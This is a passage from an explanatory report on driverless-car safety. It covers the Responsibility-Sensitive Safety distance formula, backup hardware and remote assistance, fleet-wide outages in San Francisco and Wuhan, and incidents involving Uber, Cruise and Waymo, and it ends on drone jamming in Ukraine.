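The formula describes a bad case in which the van brakes hard while the robotaxi is still speeding up. In the half-second response time, the robotaxi covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres by accelerating. It is then moving at 21 metres per second and needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The van stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The safe gap is therefore 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, about 40.4 metres. The "max" in the formula prevents a negative answer when the van is much faster than the robotaxi.

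This is close to the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach. The robotaxi is 40 metres behind the van, so it is already slightly too close, and the safe gap grows as the van slows down. RSS then requires a "proper response", in which the robotaxi may accelerate by no more than a during the response time and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

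Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. The gap must be smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, because after their speeds match, the front car slows faster and the gap keeps shrinking until both are still. The formula ensures that some space is left between them when they stop. A car that responds properly whenever the gap becomes too small therefore avoids a collision each time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the collision-free result with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

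The rule also takes little computation. The software calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and applies the strictest one, so it doesn't have to check every combination of vehicles.

Someone still has to choose the values used to calculate the safe gap. If the van can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe gap rises to about 45 metres, and a robotaxi that kept only 40 could hit it. Treating every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly would raise the gap to 65 metres, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. An extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3 metres to the gap, and a planner that took 4 seconds to respond would need 169 metres.

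RSS also assumes the car has measured its surroundings correctly. Suppose the van is moving at 10 metres per second, but the tracker reports 20. The software calculates a safe gap of 40 metres when the true figure is 59. If the detector misses the van altogether, the software has no gap to check and may let the car accelerate towards it. Someone can cause such errors deliberately with a misleading sign or false sensor signal. A car that misses a construction closure can also drive into the roadworks while keeping a safe distance from every vehicle.

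The proof covers planning but not sensing, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address separately. They want at least two independent systems to be able to detect any object, so that one can catch what the other misses. Later research has tried to build uncertain perception into the rule itself. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rule's logic, cites one such extension, PURSS.

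According to Waymo's 2025 description, the model that generates the path also supplies signals for checking it. If the validation layer relies on the same list of objects as that model, it would also miss a van that isn't on the list. Combining cameras, lidar and radar makes such an omission less likely, but it doesn't make the check independent of perception.

### Backup computers and brakes

RSS assumes that the car's equipment works. Engineers call protection against broken hardware and software bugs "functional safety", and sound decisions by a working system "nominal safety". A car needs both, since a sound decision to brake doesn't help if the computer loses power before carrying it out.

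Each Tesla with the company's current AI4 hardware has two main chips, with duplicate power supplies, sensor inputs and communication lines. According to Elluswamy, each chip holds a copy of the driving network, the two check each other, and either can drive the car if the other fails. While both work, Tesla uses them together to run more capable software, so a car that loses one chip also loses some of that capability. A disagreement between two computers isn't enough to identify which one is wrong. Some aircraft carry three so that two can outvote the third, but a car has the simpler option of stopping.

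Duplicating a part protects against a fault only if the fault doesn't affect both copies. Suppose each of two computers fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as flooding or a software bug, the car will lose both about once in a million hours, or 100 times as often. Two copies of the same network also have the same weaknesses, so if one mistakes the van for part of the background, the other probably will too.

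A driverless car's brakes need a backup because nobody is there to press the pedal. In an ordinary car, the driver can usually still slow down by pushing the pedal hard if the power assistance fails. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, has no pedals. Designers can fit two units that each build up brake pressure, such as an electric brake booster and the pump of the stability-control system, and give them separate electronics and power. Steering can have a second set of motor windings and electronics for the same reason.

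A backup brake may be weaker than the main one, which makes the safe distance longer. If the robotaxi could brake at only 2 metres per second squared, the RSS gap at 20 metres per second would grow from 40 to about 95 metres. So after its main brakes fail, the car should slow down and bring itself to a minimal risk condition, even if the backup is working.

Spare hardware doesn't help when the hardware works but the software can't decide what to do. Waymo's cars treat traffic lights that have lost power as four-way stops, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars may first ask a human for confirmation.

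## Remote human help for robotaxis, and what happens when it fails

The people who remotely help Waymo's cars work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Other robotaxi companies employ similar staff. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies what these people do and how often they step in. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, from a developer of driverless trucks. Six companies wrote that their remote staff can only advise the software and never drive the vehicle, while Tesla allows its staff to do both.

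### How a Waymo car asks for help

Suppose a car reaches roadworks where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. Waymo's *Fleet response* and the company's letter to Markey describe what happens next:

1. The car sends a request, in this case to confirm which lane the cones close. It may do this even when it could go on without help.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of question.
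3. The agent sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a 3D view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the recording.
4. The agent answers the question. In harder cases, the agent can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors now show, and then follows it, delays it or rejects it.

The agent then returns to a pool and waits for a request from any other car. Nobody watches a particular car between requests. Some requests have little to do with driving, such as a request to check whether the cabin is clean.

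Waymo says the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" and that the car usually resolves the question itself before an answer arrives, for example because traffic has moved and given it a better view. Waymo cites a video in which an agent suggests a route and the car first waits for a cyclist who is about to cross it.

A team based in the United States handles crashes and contact with the police. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

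If a car loses its connection, Waymo says it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

### Remote driving

Tesla's staff also answer requests and suggest paths, but according to the company's letter, they may take direct control in rare cases, as a last resort after everything else has failed. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when the person takes over, and the software then limits it to 10 mph. Tesla allows this because a remote driver can move a car out of a dangerous spot at once, while a field crew has to travel to it.

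Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. A remote driver sees the street as it was a moment ago, and the command to brake takes time to reach the car. According to research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. At 10 mph (about 4.5 metres per second), a car travels 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla's speed limit keeps this distance short, but the car could still hit someone standing just in front of it.

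Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close to it. If a car has stopped in a fast lane beside a hard shoulder, an agent can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. The agent decides when the car moves and which way it turns. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

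Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. That can be enough only if requests are short and infrequent. Outsiders can't check the frequency, because all seven companies in Markey's investigation refused to disclose it. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that requests per mile have fallen as its software improved.

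The investigation also found that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, and they need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one. Among the companies that disclosed delays, the typical one-way delay between vehicle and agent ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard limits it. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad.

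Markey's office treats the longer delay as a serious risk. It would be one in remote driving, but an extra tenth of a second adds little to an exchange that already takes several seconds, and the car is still responsible for avoiding a collision during that time. The objection about licences is stronger, because an agent who has never driven in the United States may know the American rule about school buses only from Waymo's training.

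A larger risk is that many cars ask for help at the same time. This example uses Waymo's 70 agents and 3,000 cars, but the other numbers are invented. In it, every car is on the road and sends one request an hour, each request takes an agent 30 seconds, and any agent can answer any request.

| | Ordinary hour | Four times the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 50 | 200 |
| Agents needed | 25 | 100 |
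| Requests 70 agents can answer per minute | 140 | 140 |
| Growth of the backlog per minute | None | 60 |

In an ordinary hour, the requests add up to 25 hours of work, so 25 agents are busy and 45 are free. When requests quadruple, the company is 30 agents short, and the backlog grows by about 60 requests a minute. After five minutes, nearly 300 cars are waiting.

If each car stands still while it waits, the backlog eventually levels off, because a waiting car sends no further requests. With these numbers, it settles at about 900 cars, or 30% of the fleet, and each request takes more than six minutes instead of 30 seconds, even though the agents work as fast as before. A car that can resolve its own question shortens the queue, so the worst case is when every car meets the same problem and has instructions to wait for a person.

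### A wrong answer in Austin

A quick answer can also be wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals.

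An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind followed it. Nobody was hurt.

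The car had already stopped correctly and would have done better without the agent's advice. The agent's mistake was not unusual on that road, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That assurance is most believable when the car's sensors contradict the agent, as with the cyclist in Waymo's video. In this case, the car had requested help because its software was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The way ahead was physically clear, so a collision check would probably have found nothing wrong.

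The office also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. At Waymo's median delay for American centres, the picture would have been about 150 milliseconds old, too short a time for the scene of a bus loading children to change much. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month before the incident.

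One possible remedy is to require two agents to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. That would catch some errors, but it would double the staff time for each such question and lengthen the queue in a busy hour.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of the electricity company PG&E contributed to a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

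Waymo (2026) and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), both filed with California's transport regulator, describe most of what followed. SFMTA submitted its filing on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments as well as itself.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals; its cars cross them without notable trouble |
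| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own facilities have power cuts |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation at dark signals rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car on its route delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
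| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about that car |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stopped driverless cars than at any other time that day |

On the day of the blackout, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some first requested confirmation from a remote agent and waited for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. So many cars sent requests at the same time that the agents fell behind, and some cars stood at junctions until an agent answered.

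Suspending the service stopped new trips but didn't move the cars already stuck, which helps explain why the reports peaked afterwards. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that this total includes cars stuck behind other traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo sent people to retrieve the cars that didn't, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority.

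The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a stopped Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The city thinks its count is far too low, because staff handling the emergency had little time to write reports. It also concedes that it often can't separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the power cut.

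Before Waymo gave its account of a backlog, several experts suspected that the mobile network had failed and cut the cars off from the agents. Philip Koopman, a driverless car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is not so clear, because the software made the cars wait.

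A level 4 system is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that level 3 may be the better description if a car waiting for advice just pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not. He has pressed SAE International for years to set a minimum standard for what counts as a safe enough stop.

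Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, it apologised for the disruption. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

### The Wuhan outage

In San Francisco, the agents could still answer, but too slowly. In Wuhan, where the Chinese technology company Baidu runs its largest fleet of Apollo Go robotaxis, the cars may have lost all contact with Baidu's systems.

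Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026 that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In an official notice, the police confirmed that a number of cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move, and that nobody was hurt. They gave "system failure" as a preliminary judgement and said they were still investigating. The notice didn't mention the network. The widely repeated figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video, as Reuters (2026) reported.

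The evidence for a network fault is indirect. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". Customer service told another passenger the same, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link between the cars and Baidu's backend was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars stopped together. That inference is reasonable, but a faulty software update could also stop many cars at once. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) considered both a communication fault and a software flaw. By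 early September, Baidu had not published the cause.

Lu's journey, normally 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Customer service did not answer his calls, and the car left the main carriageway only after the emergency button in the cabin got a response. The other passenger saw an on-screen message to keep his seat belt on and expect staff within five minutes. After ten minutes, he pressed the emergency button, reached a person within seconds and got out. Online videos showed other drivers hitting stopped robotaxis from behind.

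In April, three national agencies, including China's industry ministry, called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review safety, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The government also stopped issuing new permits, so companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, begin new trials or expand to another city. Baidu's Wuhan fleet came off the road, while its rivals kept their existing services running. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the ministries didn't respond to questions.

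The freeze lasted about three months. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported on 23 July, again citing unnamed sources, that some cities were gradually granting permits after the review ended in late June. In early August, passengers could book Apollo Go cars again in some outer districts of Wuhan.

### One stopped car and a stopped fleet

When a single car is unsure what to do, stopping is usually safest. A stationary car can't run anyone over, other drivers can steer round it, and an agent or recovery crew can give it their full attention. These advantages all depend on most other cars still moving.

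Suppose each car in a city fleet of 1,000 gets stuck once in every 1,000 hours of driving, for reasons unrelated to the other cars. The company then has about one stuck car an hour. If a power cut or a lost connection stops the whole fleet, all 1,000 get stuck within the same few minutes. Twenty crews that each need 20 minutes per car could clear 60 an hour, so the job would take almost 17 hours, even if the crews never got caught in the jam. These numbers are invented too, but they show why testing one car, however thoroughly, reveals little about a fleet, since each of the 1,000 stuck cars would pass the test if it had stopped safely.

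Robotaxis can also block one another, as Smith noticed in the pictures from San Francisco. Telling the second car in a line to proceed achieves nothing until the first has moved, so somebody has to clear the cars in the right order. A system that hands each request to the next free agent, without considering which cars are blocking others, is poorly suited to this.

Fleets could avoid some of these stops if the cars made more decisions without human help. Waymo's change for blackouts does this, but it removes a human check that the company once thought worth having. It also relies on notifying the cars of the blackout, which may not work if the power cut takes down the mobile network too. Cars could instead drive to the kerb whenever they lose contact or wait too long. Zhu says the Wuhan cars should have done so. That requires cars that can drive safely without a connection, and enough free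 kerb for hundreds of them at once.

San Francisco has asked California's regulators to make robotaxi companies write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets and test them in joint exercises with the city. Its officials are thinking of an earthquake, when stopped cars could block evacuation routes as well as ambulances. Waymo says the blackout raised no safety issue that the regulator needs to address in its current rule-making. The city also wants to know where each stop of two minutes or more happened and how long it lasted. Waymo reports those details to the regulator but claims they are confidential, so the city's planners can't tell which of the 1,593 stops were near a fire station.

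## Driving errors that software recalls did not end

The stranded cars in San Francisco and Wuhan stood still when they should have moved. A driverless car can also drive on when it should stop, even when its sensors, computers and brakes all work.

Suppose a road worker is holding up a stop sign in the car's lane. The detector may miss him, perhaps because the sun is low behind him. It may find him but label him a signpost, so the software forecasts that he will stay where he is. Or it may label him correctly while the planner prioritises something else, such as not blocking the traffic behind. Engineers usually respond to a missed or mislabelled worker by training the network on more examples. That doesn't help when the planner has the wrong priorities, because the software has already recognised the worker.

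Perception errors often come from distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it encounters in use. A network trained mostly on dry streets still produces an answer for a flooded one, and its confidence in that answer may be no lower than usual, in which case the rest of the software gets no warning.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at 44 mph with a safety operator behind the wheel. In its 2019 report, the NTSB reconstructed what the software had computed.

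| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Detected her by lidar and labelled her "other", an unknown object that it assumed was standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Returned to "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle again, now in the car's path, and began a one-second wait |
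| 0.2 | Ended the wait, began to slow down and sounded an alert |

A car travelling at 44 mph needs roughly 30 metres to stop under hard braking, and the radar detected Herzberg about 110 metres away. But Uber's design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions in its forecast, so it couldn't detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

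Uber had added the one-second wait to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard. It had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

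### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software misjudged the woman's position at the moment of impact and classified a frontal collision as a side collision. It was programmed to pull over after a side collision. One of the car's cameras showed her legs, but the software didn't classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

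A driverless car normally reaches a minimal risk condition by pulling over, which would have been sensible after a light bump in traffic. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision.

### Stopped school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around one. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo initially said that the car had approached from an angle that hid the lights and stop sign.

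Waymo later found a different cause for a series of similar events. It reported the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a defect notice it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software keeps the car out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was holding the bus up and drive on to clear the way.

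The features were already in the software and had not caused this behaviour before. The error appeared only when a new forecasting method gave them different predictions, which shows how an improvement in one part of the software can cause a fault in another.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company decided on a recall on 2 December, when every car already had the fix. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

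The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo told it about software updates. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the November release. But a district spokesman said there was another citation after the fix was complete, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo cars were still on Austin's roads at those times in January, when one passed a loading school bus after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. Two days later, the district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB.

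In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents identified in the agency's earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when the remedy was supposedly complete (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

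That is some evidence of progress, because buses such as the one in the January case carry cameras that record offenders. But the period includes the summer holidays, and violations don't lead to citations unless a camera or police officer records them. NHTSA has not yet established why the later incidents happened. In the January case, the agent's answer set the car moving, so the later incidents do not necessarily share the original cause.

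### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove in. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). About two weeks earlier, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo car in the city, according to a local report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*.

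The filing doesn't explain why the software slowed the car without stopping it. Cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of the water, so a puddle can look much like a flooded dip. Stopping on a fast road also exposes the car to traffic behind it. A planner that weighs an uncertain depth against a likely rear-end collision may choose to drive slowly. That is reasonable for a puddle, but a current can sweep the car away.

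Waymo's first remedy did not change that choice. On the day of the accident, the company changed its maps and tightened its weather controls to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it developed a final remedy. The interim restriction could work only if Waymo knew about the danger before a car reached it.

In Atlanta on 20 May, it didn't. Waymo said the streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, although it added that such alerts are only one of the things it monitors. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) follows one of its journalists, Rachael Knudsen, through a ride in which her car got stuck three times:

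- It tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park.
- It drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and took five to ten minutes to get out.
- Under a bridge, it chose the lane with deeper water while cars in the other lane were getting through.

Knudsen reported that a customer service agent twice had to reverse the car out, which seems to conflict with Waymo's statement that its remote staff only give advice. The first stop casts particular doubt on the idea of a minimal risk condition, because the car entered the hazard by looking for a safe place to stop. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

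Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. It resumed passenger rides in San Antonio in September, after updating the software to detect floodwater better and react faster to weather changes, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

Heavy rain then reached San Francisco on 18 November. Videos cited in Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) show one Waymo car stopped in a flooded crosswalk, where other drivers had to go around it. Another was disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. If the first car stopped because it had recognised the water, the software had improved since April, but a car that halts in a junction still obstructs ambulances. Waymo suspended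 its service that morning. On 23 November it suspended service again, this time before the forecast storms arrived, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, and within a year it had trouble with construction and police activity. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, the company's software engineering director, pointed out at the launch that both can be different on freeways.

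Six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and entered planned roadworks, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car went through roadworks that month, recalled signs and lights and said the car "sped up".

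The June recall covered 3,871 cars. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The report doesn't identify those hazards. One could be a slow lorry beside the cones, if the planner treated a gap between the cones as a way around it.

Waymo stopped freeway driving on 19 May, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to help cars recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a closure.

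On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

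The June update had also improved the response to emergency vehicles but, according to the filing, only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on any stretch of freeway, so the update may not have covered the November incident, although Waymo has not published its analysis.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November and announced the decision six days later. It called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where workers and equipment were present. The department said the incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective measures, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

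Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. It called the episodes largely isolated and pointed to low crash rates overall. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the order doesn't apply. The lack of injuries is a weak defence against this charge, because people working behind cones depend on drivers staying out, and the same error could have killed a worker in the lane.

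### Speed near schools

A Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the child ran out from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

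Even if both figures are right, the car may have been going too fast before it braked. NHTSA is investigating whether it was appropriately cautious near a school at drop-off time, with children around. Braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, the square of 15.9. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child.

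On 9 October 2026, NHTSA also opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence is three videos from social media and four incidents in the agency's own database, none involving a crash or injury, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026). The agency estimates that about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles are affected. The allegation is still untested, and the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to begin a formal investigation. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

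A school-zone limit often applies only at certain hours or while lights flash. The software has to read the sign and then work out whether the limit is in force. Tesla is responsible for any error in doing so, since a robotaxi has no driver to choose the speed.

### Why a repair can miss the next case

After an incident, engineers can test new software on the recording and on simulated variations of it, such as one with the bus in a different place. These tests can show that a known failure no longer occurs, but they cover only what someone has recorded or imagined. The same is true of the rare scenes that developers add to training.

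Suppose an encounter with a school bus has five features that matter: the direction of approach, the state of the bus's signals, the road layout, the behaviour of other traffic and the light. If each feature has four possible values, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Waymo's 12 citations could cover at most 12 of them. Engineers don't need to test every combination, because the software will treat many of them alike. But they have to judge correctly which ones, and a neural network may treat two scenes differently even when they look the same to a person.

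A repair that helps a car detect more real hazards can also cause more false alarms. Suppose cars pass 1,000 groups of cones, of which 10 close the lane and 990 stand beside it. A detector that wrongly reports a closure for 2% of the harmless groups will cause about 20 needless slowdowns. If engineers make it more sensitive so that it catches all 10 real closures, that 2% might become 5%, or about 50 needless slowdowns, some of them in fast traffic. Uber's one-second wait in Tempe was meant to suppress such false alarms, but it used up the time in which the car could still have braked.

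Errors also spread differently in a fleet than among human drivers. Cars with the same software share its weaknesses, as two copies of a network in one car do, so whatever misleads the first car is likely to mislead the next. That would explain how three Waymo cars could enter the same closure near Burlingame. The August 2025 release put the school bus error into about 3,000 cars within weeks, and one update could then correct it in all of them just as quickly.

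Waymo can sometimes respond without waiting for new software by changing the maps its cars use, as it did after the San Antonio flood. When one car enters a closure, a map change can keep the rest of the fleet out if someone notices before the next car arrives.

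## How a jammed drone reaches a target that a person chose

Waymo can send its cars a corrected map because they normally stay connected. An attack drone in Ukraine often loses its connection in the last seconds of its flight, when it cannot stop and wait for advice.

Most of these drones are FPVs ("first-person view"), small aircraft, usually with four propellers, that a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. According to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), FPVs cause 60% of Russia's losses, and Ukrainian factories can build more than 8 million a year.

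### What a jammer cuts

An ordinary FPV drone needs two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the video it sends back. Many drones also receive satellite navigation signals. A jammer can block any of these signals. The pilot can't steer if it blocks the commands, or see where the drone is going if it blocks the video. An FPV pilot who can see the ground may manage without satellite navigation, but a drone flying hundreds of kilometres along a planned route needs another way to calculate its position.

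A jammer is usually closer to the drone than the pilot is, so its signal arrives stronger. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 200 metres from it, the noise arrives 2,500 times as strong as the commands. Satellite navigation signals are even easier to jam, because they come from about 20,000 km up. The video receiver is beside the pilot, farther from the jammer, but the drone's transmitter is small, and its signal weakens as the drone dives behind trees and buildings.

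CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with big generators cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers also disrupt its own drones. Ukrainian officers claim that one of their systems, Lima, stops 70 to 95% of radio-controlled drones in its area, but Fakti.bg's *Ukraine seeks response to new Russian air offensive* describes that figure as unverified.

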